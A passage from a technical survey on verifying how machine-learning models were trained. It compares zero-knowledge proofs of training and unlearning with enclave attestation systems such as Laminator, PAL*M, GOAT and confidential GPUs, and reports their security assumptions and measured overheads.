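*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system for deep networks that makes proofs of training very quick to check. Kaizen combines the proofs of successive steps into one, so the verifier's work doesn't grow with the length of the run or the size of the data set. For a version of the image-recognition network VGG-11 with 10 million weights, the final proof is 1.63 megabytes and the verifier checks it in 0.13 seconds.

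However, the prover needs 15 minutes for each training step on 16 pictures. One pass through 50,000 pictures has 3,125 steps and would take about 33 days to prove. Srivastava and colleagues trained and audited a comparable step in 6 seconds, 150 times as fast.

Liang and colleagues list two other systems for comparison. ZKAudit needed 328 seconds per step for a network with 3.5 million weights, with a 9-kilobyte proof. Confidential-DPproof needed 100 hours for a model with 41,000 weights, because it also proves that the training protected individuals' data by a stated amount. Its auditor has to stay online throughout.

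The largest model for which anyone seems to have proved a real training step has 13 billion weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that VeriLoRA took about 250 seconds to prove one step of LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. At that speed, 1,000 steps would take almost three days to prove, which a company might tolerate for an important job. But the proof covers only the fine-tuning, not where the original weights came from. For ordinary training, in which all the weights change, the largest networks they mention have tens of millions of weights.

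They also cite an estimate that proving the training of a leading model would multiply the computation by about 500,000. If costs rose in proportion, a training run costing $100 million would cost $50 trillion to prove.

### Proving less than the whole run

One way to reduce this computation is to leave training out of the proof. Liang and colleagues call their system a proof of training, but it proves a test result. The provider commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses some texts, and the provider proves how well the committed model predicts them. Because the weights are already fixed, the provider can't tune the model to the test. For a model with 13 billion weights, the proof takes an estimated 131 seconds to produce and less than half a second to check. These times are sums of separate measurements, some of them interpolated, rather than timings of a complete proof.

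Such a proof is useful for claims about what a model can do. But a company that stole its model, or trained it on forbidden data, could produce the proof as easily as an honest company. An auditor could submit a disputed text and check whether the model predicts it suspiciously well. This is a membership inference test with a verified score, and whether the text was in the training data remains as uncertain as in any other such test.

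Tan and colleagues instead prove how close the finished model is to the best possible one for the committed data. The proof no longer depends on the number of steps or the seed. This is useful for unlearning because the provider can't gain anything by choosing batches strategically. But if removing a photo moves the best model by less than the permitted distance, the old model may also pass. The method also requires a convex problem, where training can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. This includes logistic regression but not deep networks.

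Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to prove that randomly chosen parts of a real training run were computed correctly. During training, the provider would publish hashes of selected intermediate results in every layer. When the auditor picks a step, the provider would load the saved weights, repeat the step on its GPUs and prove that the results match the hashes. It would then prove that randomly chosen operations within the step are correct, in the GPU's own number format. The proof would cover the calculation that actually took place, but could miss errors outside the sample.

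They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights, not counting the proofs. One copy of those weights takes up 810 gigabytes, so keeping a copy from each of the last 100 steps would take 81 terabytes. To check earlier steps, the provider would have to keep every copy or be able to replay the run exactly from older checkpoints.

The design is a serious answer to the estimate of 500,000, but nobody has built it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a working prototype to take about three years and list thirteen open problems. The design doesn't yet cover models trained with reinforcement learning or models that activate only a fraction of their weights for each word, and many current models fall into one or both groups.

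### Proofs of unlearning

To prove exact unlearning, a provider can retrain without the disputed data and prove every step. *zkUnlearner* adds a way of switching examples off. The provider commits once to the full data set and then to a list of bits, one per example, where 1 means keep and 0 means remove. The proof uses this gradient:

(1/N) · Σ bᵢ · ∇L(W; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here bᵢ is the bit for example i, and N is the number of examples whose bit is 1. Suppose a batch contains two examples with gradients 1 and 3, and someone asks for the second to be removed. The mean gradient is then 1 instead of 2. The equations stay the same for every request, so the provider doesn't have to prepare a new proof system each time. The provider also can't quietly add replacement data, because the original commitment still applies. When a later request arrives, the provider has to multiply the new bits by the old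 ones, so removed examples stay removed.

None of this prevents forging as long as the provider chooses the batches, so *zkUnlearner* selects them with a verifiable random function. This function produces a random-looking number and a proof that nobody tampered with it. With 1,024 examples, one of them removed, and batches of ten, a forger who chooses freely can search about 3 × 10²³ possible batches. The random draw leaves only the 103 batches of that epoch. This makes a close match far less likely, though *zkUnlearner* doesn't give a probability. The protection depends on the provider not being able to try many keys and keep the most convenient draw.

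Random batches don't help if the data set contains a near-copy of the removed photo, since an honest run would also use that copy. In this case the provider has to prove, before each update, whether any example in the batch has a gradient within a set distance of the removed photo's. The proof flags such examples, but what to do with them is an open question. Removing them might infringe the rights of the people who supplied them, and someone could abuse a rule requiring their removal to get other people's data deleted.

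The provider must still have the removed photo while it retrains, because it has to compare gradients with the photo's. The person who asked for removal therefore gets a proof about the model even though the company has kept the photo.

The reported speeds come from toy models. On an ordinary PC processor, one step on 50 examples took 0.94 seconds to prove for a network with four inputs, four hidden units and four outputs. The test for near-copies took another 0.62 seconds for a simpler model. The proof is only 192 bytes long and takes 0.2 seconds to check. Proving time grows with the number of steps, so a 12,000-step run of this network, which has about 40 weights, would take about three hours to prove. The version tested also needs a trusted setup, a one-off procedure that creates the system's public parameters. Anyone who kept the secret numbers from that procedure could forge proofs.

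### The alternatives compared

The alternatives to enclaves depend on the size of the model and who may see the data. If the model is small and the provider trusts an auditor with its data, the auditor can practically rerun the computation exactly, without involving a chip maker. A provider that won't show its data to anyone needs a zero-knowledge proof, but for models with billions of weights, published systems can prove at most individual fine-tuning steps.

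| | Exact re-execution | Commitments and data tests | Zero-knowledge proofs of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main assumption | At least one auditor is honest | Models briefly overfit recent data, and somebody independent witnesses the commitments | The cryptography holds and, in some systems, the setup was honest |
| Cost | 1.2–1.4 times the training time, plus a second run at 1.3–1.7 times | An estimated 0.5–1.5% of training for hashing intermediate results, plus the tests | 518–4,200 times the training time for logistic regression; 15 minutes per step for 10 million weights |
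| Largest demonstrated model | 117 million weights (further training of GPT-2) | Commitment scheme designed for 405 billion weights, not built | Tens of millions of weights for ordinary training; 13 billion for one LoRA step |
| Disclosure of data | The auditor sees everything | Commitments reveal nothing, but a tester needs the data and checkpoints | None |

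## How an enclave certifies a training run

A zero-knowledge proof lets the verifier check the calculation itself, but nobody can yet produce one for the full training of a large model. An enclave, a part of the processor that isolates a program from the machine's owner, replaces that check with a signature. The provider runs an ordinary training program inside the enclave, and the processor signs a report identifying the program. The verifier doesn't rerun the training, so the report proves only what the signature covers, and only if nothing but the processor could have produced that signature.

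### From the chip's secret to a signed report

Attestation starts in the factory, where the chip maker gives each processor a secret that its owner isn't supposed to be able to read. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a study of NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, describes one version. NVIDIA fuses a unique identity key into every GPU and issues a certificate for it, a signed statement that the key belongs to a genuine device. The GPU combines its secret with hashes of its firmware, the built-in software that runs the chip, to derive a second key pair, called the attestation key. Altered firmware would produce a different key pair. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key, through the device's certificate, to NVIDIA's root certificate.

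Intel's processors require more steps. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) explains that Intel supplies two small enclaves of its own. One, the quoting enclave, generates the attestation key. The other checks that key and certifies it using another key, for which Intel has issued a certificate.

The chip also has to record what it is running. When someone starts a virtual machine under Intel TDX, the hardware hashes its initial firmware into a register that nobody can change while the machine runs. Four more registers record what the machine loads afterwards, such as the operating system. *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023) gives the rule for updating them:

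Rₙₑw = SHA-384(Rₒₗd ∥ v)

R is the register, v is the new entry, the double bars join the two, and SHA-384 is a standard hash function. Software can add entries but can't erase any. To hide an extra program it had loaded, a provider would need to find other entries that produce the same final value, which is practically impossible.

Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, set out how a request for an attestation then proceeds on such a machine:

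1. The person who wants the attestation sends a fresh random number, called the challenge.
2. The program in the enclave does its work and hashes its inputs and outputs. It puts these hashes and the challenge into a field reserved for its own data.
3. The processor produces a report with the measurements and this field, and adds an authentication code computed with a key that software can't reach.
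4. The quoting enclave checks the code and signs the report with the attestation key. The signed report is known as a quote.
5. The verifier checks the signature and the challenge, compares the measurements with the expected ones, and then looks at the hashes of the inputs and outputs.

The report needs the authentication code because it passes through software that the provider controls between steps 3 and 4. The challenge stops the provider from answering a new request with an old quote. *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (2026) gives the size of the program's own field as 64 bytes, enough for two ordinary hashes. A program with more to report can write a longer statement and put a hash of that statement in the field.

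An enclave's quote has protections against forgery that a training log lacks. The provider owns the machine and decides what to load on it, so it could load a program that signs false statements about training. But the chip would measure that program, and the program's hash would not match the one the verifier expects. If the provider edited a genuine quote, the signature would no longer verify. If it imitated an enclave in software, it would not have a key certified by the chip maker.

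Chantasantitam and colleagues checked their protocol with a tool that searches for ways to break it. They found that someone who controls the host software can't forge or replay a quote, assuming the hardware works as described and nobody attacks it physically.

The verifier now has to trust the chip maker instead of the provider. *Efficient Deep Learning on Multi-Source Private Data* (Hynes, Cheng and Song, 2018) explains that using Intel's enclaves requires trusting Intel, its private key, and the keys it assigns to each processor. The paper calls this a strong assumption. Anyone who extracted an attestation key from a chip could use it to sign any claim.

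The verifier also relies on whoever worked out the expected measurement. A measurement is meaningful only once somebody has reviewed the program's source code, built the program and computed the hash. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the list of expected values must be up to date. A genuine quote may be for last year's version of a program, in which someone has since discovered a flaw.

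### Three kinds of enclave

Chip makers offer enclaves of very different sizes, which affects how much a matching measurement is worth:

| | Process enclave (Intel SGX) | Confidential virtual machine (Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP) | Confidential GPU (NVIDIA H100, Blackwell) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it isolates | Part of one application's memory | A whole virtual machine with its operating system | The GPU and its connection to a confidential virtual machine |
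| What the measurement covers | The program and libraries in the enclave at the start | The initial firmware, then whatever the machine records as it loads | The GPU's firmware, driver and configuration |
| Software the verifier has to trust | The program and its libraries | The same, plus an operating system | The GPU's firmware and driver, plus everything in the virtual machine |

A process enclave can be small enough for a person to read all of its code. Hynes and colleagues wrote a training system for SGX with a runtime of only 1,500 lines. They estimated that putting a standard numerical library in an enclave, with the operating-system functions it needs, would mean trusting more than 100,000 lines. Most developers would still rather use their usual tools, which make the enclave large.

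A confidential virtual machine can run existing software unchanged, but the verifier has to trust an entire operating system. A matching measurement confirms that this is the expected operating system but doesn't rule out flaws in it.

A confidential GPU can't certify a training run by itself, because its report doesn't cover the training program. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the verifier checks a quote for the virtual machine together with a report from the GPU. The hardware encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPU, and between GPUs when there are several. The GPU releases the keys for this traffic only after it passes attestation. If a provider attached an ordinary GPU instead, the verifier would notice the missing GPU report.

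### Laminator's proof of training

*LAMINATOR* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) connects particular data with a particular model, which a quote for the training program alone doesn't do. It has separate enclaves for describing a data set, training a model, testing it and answering queries with it.

The training enclave runs on Intel SGX. Before it starts, a tool called Gramine hashes the Python code, the machine-learning library PyTorch and all other program files into the enclave's measurement. The program then reads the data, the architecture and the settings from the provider's disk, and hashes each file while copying it into protected memory. The provider therefore can't present one file for hashing and substitute another for training. When training ends, the program hashes the finished model, and the enclave issues this statement:

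Sign("proof of training", h(M), h(A), h(D), h(T))

M is the finished model, A the architecture, D the data, T the settings (such as the learning rate and the number of epochs), and h the hash function.

The verifier doesn't re-run the training to check the enclave's statement, so the check needs no tolerance for rounding differences between chips. The hashes identify the files the program used and the weights it produced. The verifier doesn't need to see the data either.

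The verifier keeps a table that lists, for each expected measurement, what a program with that measurement may assert. A program for testing accuracy thus can't issue a proof of training, even from a genuine enclave. (Rounding still causes a little trouble. Laminator's statements may not contain decimal numbers as such, since the check might round them differently, so a test score has to appear as text.)

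Producing an attestation takes very little time. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) presented an early version in *Poster: Machine Learning Property Attestations using TEEs*, where they trained a small network with three convolutional layers for 10 epochs on CIFAR-10. Starting the enclave took 36.5 seconds, training took 514 seconds, and producing the attestation took 0.005 seconds. By comparison, Kaizen's zero-knowledge proofs take 15 minutes for a single training step.

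The full version of Laminator gave similar results for other kinds of data:

| Task | Weights | Time without attestation | Added by hashing and attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting income from census records | 12,290 | 10.95 seconds | 0.035 seconds |
| Judging from a photo whether a person is under 30 | 14.7 million | 644 minutes | 1.39 seconds |
| Telling positive film reviews from negative ones | 2.0 million | 3,564 minutes | 0.12 seconds |

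Hashing 100 megabytes of photos took most of the 1.39 seconds. The signature took about 0.03 seconds regardless of model size, because it covers only a short hash. The times without attestation were also measured inside the enclave, so the table doesn't show any slowdown from the enclave itself. The table also shows the limits of training without a GPU, since a model with 2 million weights took two and a half days.

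### Five fields and the false claims they rule out

Suppose a company claims to have trained an image model from scratch on 2 million licensed photos for 20 epochs. If we combine the hashes from Laminator with the challenge from PAL\*M, and treat the architecture as part of the settings, the attested statement has five fields:

| Field | False claim that it rules out |
|---|---|
| Measurement of the training program | "The reviewed program did this", when another program signed whatever hashes the company gave it |
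| Hash of the data | "We used these 2 million photos", when the program read a different set, or the same set with 10,000 photos added |
| Hash of the architecture and settings | "We trained for 20 epochs", when the program stopped after two |
| Hash of the finished model | "This is the model that came out", when the company is offering another one |
| Challenge | "We produced this in answer to your request", when the quote is left over from an earlier run |

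One signature covers all five fields, so the company can't combine the data hash from an honest run on licensed photos with the model hash from a run on photos it had no right to use.

The first field matters because the program determines what the other hashes mean. Setting the learning rate close to zero let forgers pass off invented checkpoints as training. If the program accepted starting weights from outside, a thief could load a stolen model and use the same trick to run 20 epochs that hardly changed it, and the quote would still be genuine. The reviewed program therefore has to draw the starting weights itself or include a hash of them in the statement. PAL\*M includes the hash for fine-tuning, where training has to begin from an existing model.

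The hash of the data shows which files the program read, but not where the company got them. Laminator lets an outside organisation certify that a hash belongs to a particular well-known data set, but there may be no such organisation for a company's private collection.

### From data to model to output

A customer usually cares more about the answers they get than about the training run. Suppose one attested statement links data set D to model M, and another links M to an answer to the customer's question. If the hash of M is the same in both, the customer knows that the answer came from a model trained on D. Without the second statement, the provider could show a valid proof of training for one model and use another to answer the customer. A third statement could give M's accuracy on a test set.

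Attesting every answer is fairly slow compared with computing it. In Laminator's tests, an attestation took 23 to 32 milliseconds, while the smallest model needed less than one millisecond to load and answer. Duddu and colleagues suggest that the enclave generate a signing key when it starts, have the hardware attest to that key once, and sign the answers with it. Signing an answer this way took 0.2 to 5 milliseconds. The enclave can also hash the weights once at startup instead of for every answer, as in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), where it reuses the hash in statements that also cover the user's input, the fixed instructions given to the model, and the output.

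A chain of hashes breaks whenever the model file changes, even for a legitimate reason. Providers often compress a model before deploying it by storing its weights with fewer digits, which changes its hash. *Attestable Audits* (2025) handles this with an attestation that links the hash of the original model to that of the compressed one. A second attestation then ties the compressed model, the audit program and the audit data to the result of a safety test.

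Data sets that don't fit into protected memory need another kind of hash, because the training program reads their examples from the provider's disk in random order and the provider could change a file after the program has hashed it. In PAL\*M, the program hashes each example as it uses it, multiplies the hashes together and keeps the remainder after division by a large prime number. If three examples had the hashes 3, 5 and 7 and the prime were 11, the product would be 105 and the remainder 6, in whatever order the program read them. If the provider swapped the second example for one with the hash 4, the remainder would be 7. The program also joins each example to its position in the data set before hashing it, so the provider can't deliver example 8 when the program asks for example 7.

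The resulting hash differs from an ordinary hash of the same data, which may be the only hash the verifier has. Another attestation can show that both hashes come from the same data set.

Chantasantitam and colleagues used PAL\*M to train the 124-million-weight GPT-2 on a collection of novels, with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100. Hashing the examples one by one lengthened the run by 5.9%. When the data fit in memory, the program needed to hash it only once, which added about three seconds to a 402-minute run.

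### Which program wrote the output

Each of Laminator's enclaves does one job, so its measurement indicates what kind of program produced the output. A confidential virtual machine can contain many programs. Its quote establishes which software the machine loaded, but *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) points out that this guarantees nothing about what the machine computes afterwards.

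A virtual machine might host a large model, which a customer has paid to use, and a small one. An attacker could exploit a flaw in a shared software library to overwrite the large model's answer with the small model's. The code that prepares the report would then hash the answer it finds in memory, and the chip would sign it. The measurements would all be as expected, because nobody changed the software that the machine loaded. A similar flaw could let an attacker replace a newly trained model's weights just before the program hashes them. This is a realistic worry because researchers have repeatedly found serious flaws in PyTorch and other common machine-learning libraries.

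The customer needs a proof of execution, which must show that the requested operation was installed, that it ran when requested, and that nothing else has changed the output since. Engineers had developed such proofs for very small devices, using special hardware that servers lack. EVOLVE, which Chantasantitam and colleagues presented after PAL\*M, produces them in software inside a confidential virtual machine.

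EVOLVE consists of a modified compiler and a monitor. When the developer builds the software, the compiler changes nearly every instruction that writes to memory so that the write has to go through the monitor. It leaves out writes to the temporary storage for local variables, which is in a separate area of memory. Jumps whose destination depends on data also have to go through the monitor. The monitor is part of the virtual machine's firmware, so the chip measures it along with everything else.

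When a request arrives, the monitor marks one operation as the authorised one, for instance the large model. Only that operation may write to the area reserved for the output. If any other code tries to, the monitor blocks the write and records a violation. It keeps the record in four flags:

- The first becomes 1 when the operation begins.
- The second becomes 1 when it finishes.
- The third starts at 1 and drops to 0 after a forbidden write.
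- The fourth starts at 1 and drops to 0 after a forbidden jump.

At the end, the monitor places the input, the output and the flags in the report that the chip signs. The verifier accepts the output only if all four flags are 1. In the example with the two models, the third flag would be 0.

The checks made each request take 1.07 times as long on average for models built from decision trees, and 2.13 times as long for small neural networks. Each monitored write adds about half a microsecond, so a model that does little calculation between writes slows down the most. The worst case took 3.73 times as long.

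EVOLVE is still far from certifying the training of a modern model. Chantasantitam and colleagues tested it only on answering queries, with models of up to 29 megabytes. It doesn't yet work with an ordinary operating system, and its monitor can't observe what a GPU writes to memory. They verified the individual checks mathematically, but not the whole monitor. For now, a provider can reduce the problem by giving each training run its own virtual machine with as little other software as possible. That seems a modest burden for a run lasting days or weeks, though it doesn't remove flaws in the training software itself.

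### Chains across several companies

The statements so far could all come from one provider, but several companies often work on the same model. One might clean a collection of texts, a cloud company might train a model on it, and a third might adapt the model for customer service. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system for tracking a model through all of these steps.

At each step, the company running the machines uses a program that hashes all inputs and outputs and records the software and settings. The program signs this record with a key generated in an enclave. The record also includes a hash of the record that came with each input, which Laminator's statements omit. The third company's record is therefore tied to the model it started from and, through that model's record, to the texts and how the first company cleaned them. If the first company later changed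 its record, the hashes would no longer match.

The records go into a public log to which companies can add entries but from which they can't remove any. A verifier then works through three stages:

1. Check that the expected parties signed the records and that the files have the expected hashes.
2. Check the evidence from the enclaves that the right software ran.
3. Follow the chain back as far as the verifier's own rules require.

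Spoczynski and colleagues assume that data suppliers, cloud companies and the websites that distribute models may all cheat, possibly together, but they trust whoever runs the log. They expect the log to reveal dependencies that a company has failed to declare, which it can do if a recorded step uses a file that has no record of its own. However, if a company trains a second model on another machine and submits nothing, the log will contain no evidence of it.

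Spoczynski and colleagues built a prototype on Intel TDX and used it to adapt two existing language models, one of them BERT, an older model that many companies still use. The records added less than 8% to the training time. They call this result preliminary and give few details.

The prototype's enclave also doesn't certify the GPU, as Chantasantitam and colleagues point out in their paper on PAL\*M. They add that Atlas hashes whole files, so a provider might change a large data set on disk between hashing and training. The two systems could work together, with PAL\*M certifying each step, including the GPU, and Atlas storing the statements and linking them across companies.

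## What enclave training costs

In Laminator's tests, attesting a training run by hashing the files and signing the statement took less than two seconds. Running the training program under protection also takes longer than running it without, and the size of the slowdown depends on the hardware and the baseline used for comparison.

### Why protected training is slower

An enclave on an ordinary processor adds work in two places. The processor encrypts everything it writes to main memory and decrypts it when reading it back. A program in a process enclave also can't call the operating system directly, so the processor has to leave the enclave and re-enter it whenever the program reads a file or starts a thread.

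Neither slows training much, because training spends most of its time in short loops over numbers already in the processor's cache. Hynes and colleagues trained two small image-recognition networks inside SGX, which took 9% and 5% longer than on the same processor without an enclave. Those figures include the time spent adding noise to protect individuals' data and hiding the program's pattern of memory access.

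Spoczynski and colleagues cite similar work by Chrapek and others, who reported an overhead of less than 10% for language models such as Llama 2 in SGX and TDX. Spoczynski's team describes that work as a fine-tuning system but doesn't say whether the overhead is for fine-tuning or answering queries, so the figure is weak evidence about training.

These percentages are for CPUs, but developers train large models on GPUs. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026) estimated that fine-tuning small language models entirely inside a CPU enclave takes 8.0 to 9.2 times as long as on a single GPU. They extrapolated the language-model figures from five timed steps because full runs would have taken too long. For an image-recognition network, the factor was 20. An enclave therefore needs a GPU to be practical for training. The enclave can supervise an ordinary, untrusted GPU, or the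 GPU can be part of the protected system.

### Supervising an ordinary GPU

*GOAT* (Asvadishirehjini, Kantarcioglu and Malin, 2020) uses an SGX enclave to control training and a GPU to do most of the arithmetic. The enclave chooses the starting weights and the examples in each batch. The GPU computes the gradient and returns it to the enclave, which updates the weights. The enclave also repeats the GPU's calculation for randomly chosen steps, and if it finds a false result, it does not sign the finished model.

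As with random checks of a training log, if a share c of the gradients is false, n random checks miss all of them with probability (1 − c)ⁿ. If 0.5% of the gradients are false, the chance that 1,838 checks miss them all is less than 1 in 10,000. In a run of 200,000 steps, that many checks cover only 0.9% of the training.

An attacker who needs only a few false steps is much harder to catch. Five false steps in the same run would escape those 1,838 checks about 95% of the time. GOAT therefore limits how much a single step can change the model by clipping every entry of the gradient to a narrow range before the enclave applies it. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the limit was 0.0005 and the learning rate was 0.1, so one step could move a weight by at most 0.00005, ignoring momentum, which carries part of earlier updates forward.

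To test this, Asvadishirehjini and colleagues tried to plant backdoors, hidden patterns in a picture that make the model give the attacker's chosen answer. With the limit in place, the attacker had to keep submitting false gradients for many steps. Attacks at randomly chosen steps failed altogether. The limit barely harmed honest training as long as the learning rate suited the task.

The enclave can also check a step without repeating all of it. Most of the work in training consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Multiplying two tables with N rows and N columns takes N³ multiplications by the usual method. Suppose the GPU claims that A·B = C. The enclave draws a random list r of N numbers and does the following:

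1. Multiply B by r.
2. Multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r and compare the two answers.

This check takes 3N² multiplications, so if N is 1,000, the enclave does 3 million instead of a billion. If the GPU changed a single entry of C, the answers will agree only if the number in the matching place of r is zero. This almost never happens when the enclave draws the numbers in r from a large enough set, and the enclave can repeat the test with a new r to be more certain.

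In practice the saving was much smaller. On ImageNet, checking a step became about 2.2 times as fast for VGG networks, but only 1.2 times as fast for ResNets. The test helped less on CIFAR-10, mainly because its small images lead to smaller tables, most of which already fit in the enclave's memory. Asvadishirehjini and colleagues report that combining the test with random checking made training 2 to 20 times as fast as in the enclave alone. Training in the enclave alone is so slow that this speedup doesn't show how much longer a company would wait than with an unsupervised GPU.

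The matrix test also assumes exact arithmetic, while GPUs normally round. Any system that compares a GPU's results with a CPU's has to allow for some difference even when no one has cheated, a problem proof-of-learning also had.

### Checking private training on one GPU

Ge and colleagues address the rounding problem. They want to certify that a company trained a model with differential privacy. In the usual method, the training program limits the length of each example's gradient, averages the gradients and adds random noise. The noise makes the model less accurate, so a company has a reason to leave it out and claim to have added it.

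Their enclave is a confidential virtual machine on an AMD processor. A training step works like this:

1. The GPU computes the shortened, averaged gradient for a batch that the enclave has determined, and sends it to the enclave.
2. Only then does the enclave decide at random whether to check the step.
3. The enclave sends the GPU a seed for the noise. Both add the same noise and update their own copies of the weights.
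4. If the step is due for a check, the enclave recomputes the gradient in the background while training continues.

The enclave signs a certificate only after every check passes. If it checks 10% of the steps, it has a 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%, chance of catching a company that submits 50 false gradients.

A company could still hide a small false change within the tolerance at every step, much as the forgers of training logs did. So the enclave adds up the differences it finds and stops the run if the total exceeds a limit. If a difference is unusually large, the enclave repeats the calculation at higher precision before adding it to the total. For GPT-2, Ge and colleagues calculate that the changes hidden over a whole run add up to at most about ten fully false gradients, with at most a 5% chance that a run exceeds this and still passes.

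Some of the measured times for one epoch, with the estimate for training wholly in the enclave, are:

| Model and task | GPU alone | 10% of steps checked | 15% of steps checked | Wholly in the CPU enclave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, turning restaurant data into sentences | 302 s | 315 s (+4.4%) | 345 s (+14.2%) | 2,549 s |
| RoBERTa-base, judging whether one sentence follows from another | 632 s | 726 s (+14.9%) | 798 s (+26.3%) | 5,023 s |
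| RoBERTa-large, same task | 1,873 s | 2,126 s (+13.5%) | 2,439 s (+30.2%) | 15,863 s |

The jump between 10% and 15% occurs because the enclave takes eight or nine times as long as the GPU to process a step. Checking 10% of steps already keeps the enclave busy for most of the run. At 15%, it falls behind and the GPU has to wait.

This limits how far the design can scale. The enclave in these tests used 64 processor cores to supervise a single GPU. If eight GPUs shared the work perfectly, the same enclave could check only about 1.4% of the steps without falling behind, and its chance of catching at least one of 50 false gradients would drop to about one half. A company would have to buy far more processors to avoid that drop.

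The experiments also used LoRA fine-tuning, in which the GPU sends the enclave gradients for only a small set of added weights. Training all the weights of a 7-billion-weight model would require sending 28 gigabytes at every step, at 4 bytes per weight. On the other hand, the tests used a recent GPU, the RTX PRO 6000, although the system is meant for older ones. An enclave would keep up more easily with a slower GPU, so the relative overhead might be lower on older hardware.

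The certificate does not prove that every gradient is genuine. Ge and colleagues tolerate fewer than 50 false gradients because, in the attacks they tried, 50 improved the model's score by less than one point on five of six tasks and by 2.3 points on the sixth. Tests also found no measurable increase in leaked training data. But these attacks aimed to make the model more accurate. If a company instead used its false gradients to expose one person's data, the researchers' theorem allows the privacy loss to grow by a factor of hundreds. Ten false gradients would escape detection 35% of the time.

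### Training on confidential GPUs

If the GPU is part of the protected system, the enclave doesn't need to repeat the GPU's calculations. They run at almost full speed in confidential mode, so nearly all the extra time comes from encrypting the data that enters and leaves the chip.

Confidential computing slows data transfer between the processor and the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports rates of 3.5 to 10 gigabytes per second in different tests, compared with about 52 without protection. At the lowest rate, loading 82 gigabytes of weights onto one GPU would take 23 seconds instead of 1.6. This delay hardly matters if the weights are loaded once, but training also needs a steady supply of examples. In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that encrypting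 batches of 1,024 pictures took 6% to 9% of the running time of two ResNets on two GPUs.

Commands to the GPU also pass through an encrypted channel. Each command took 15.7 microseconds in the Blackwell tests, compared with 3.45 without protection. This made generation take 2.4 times as long for a simulated language model that issued 181 small commands for every word. When the software recorded the commands in advance and sent them as one, the slowdown was 4%.

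The single-GPU results in that study are for answering queries, not for training. Speed fell by less than 1% to about 48%, depending mostly on the software. The largest loss was in a program that sent commands to the GPU one at a time. In another program, the GPU normally starts on the next word while the processor collects the last one. Confidential mode made the GPU wait, which reduced speed by up to 39% until a patch restored the overlap. These delays probably matter less in training, because a training step gives the GPU much more work between interruptions.

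### Communication between GPUs

Large models need many GPUs, and these have to exchange results at every step. In data-parallel training, each GPU holds a full copy of the model, computes a gradient from its own examples, and then averages it with the others. The GPUs usually do this by passing pieces of the gradient around a ring. With n GPUs, one round of averaging takes 2(n − 1) transfers, and for each transfer a GPU has to encrypt what it sends and decrypt what it receives. If the software splits the gradient into k portions, every GPU performs this many cryptographic operations per step:

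4k(n − 1)

For ResNet-50, k was 5, so four GPUs needed 60 operations each. For GPT-2-XL, k was 142, so they needed 1,704 each. Splitting the gradient normally saves time because the GPUs can send the first portions while still computing the rest, but under encryption each extra portion adds a delay.

Lee and colleagues found that training on four GPUs took 8.7 times as long on average with protection as without it, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL. Sending data in larger portions cut the number of transfers for GPT-2-XL from 145 to 9 and reduced the slowdown on four GPUs to about 3 times.

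The overhead on current hardware is probably lower than these results suggest. NVIDIA hadn't released the drivers for such a setup, so Lee and colleagues ran their own encryption programs on unprotected GPUs. Their running times were within 16% of those on a real confidential H100, but that comparison used a single GPU and so couldn't test encryption between GPUs. GPT-2-XL also processed only one example per GPU at each step, so the GPUs did very little computation for each exchange of a full gradient.

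Blackwell GPUs can encrypt the traffic on the links between them, and the direct measurements are much better. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* compared training on eight B200s in one machine with confidential mode on and off:

| Model | Time per step, unprotected | Time per step, confidential | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion weights, 16-bit numbers | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
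| 41 billion weights, 8-bit numbers | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| About 43 billion weights, only some active for each word | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

The study attributes the whole slowdown to encrypted communication. Bandwidth between the GPUs fell by 11% to 18% for plain copying. For the collective operations used in training, the study reports a 10% loss, but the speeds it lists imply 13% to 16%. The 8-bit version was slower than the 16-bit one even without protection, so it may have been poorly tuned.

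These figures come from a company, Confidential.ai, and independent researchers should replicate them. They are still the better guide to a machine with eight B200s, because they were measured on real confidential hardware running models of a realistic size. If costs rise in proportion to time, a 13% slowdown would add $13 million to a $100 million training run. That is a lot of money for a certificate, but far less than a zero-knowledge proof would add, with its estimated 500,000-fold overhead.

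### Beyond one machine

The largest models train on thousands of GPUs in many machines, and the evidence doesn't cover training at that scale. A GPU normally sends data straight to the network card, but the B200s can't do this in confidential mode. The data has to take the slow encrypted path through the processor's memory in both machines.

If two of these machines each trained a copy of the 41-billion-weight model, they would exchange 82 gigabytes of gradients after every step. At the measured speeds, moving the data out of eight GPUs would take roughly one to three seconds, and moving the other machine's data in would take as long again. Together these transfers would add two to six seconds to a 14-second step, not counting time on the network, though software could do some of the transfer during calculation. A new standard called TDISP would let the GPU and the network card exchange data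 directly within the protected system, but the hardware and drivers for it were not yet available for these machines.

The Blackwell study also measured only speed and left out attestation. Chantasantitam and colleagues used PAL\*M to train a GPT-2 with attested statements about its data and GPU, but it had 124 million weights, about 1/330 as many as the 41-billion-weight model. None of the attested training runs described here comes from a frontier developer.

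### Costs other than time

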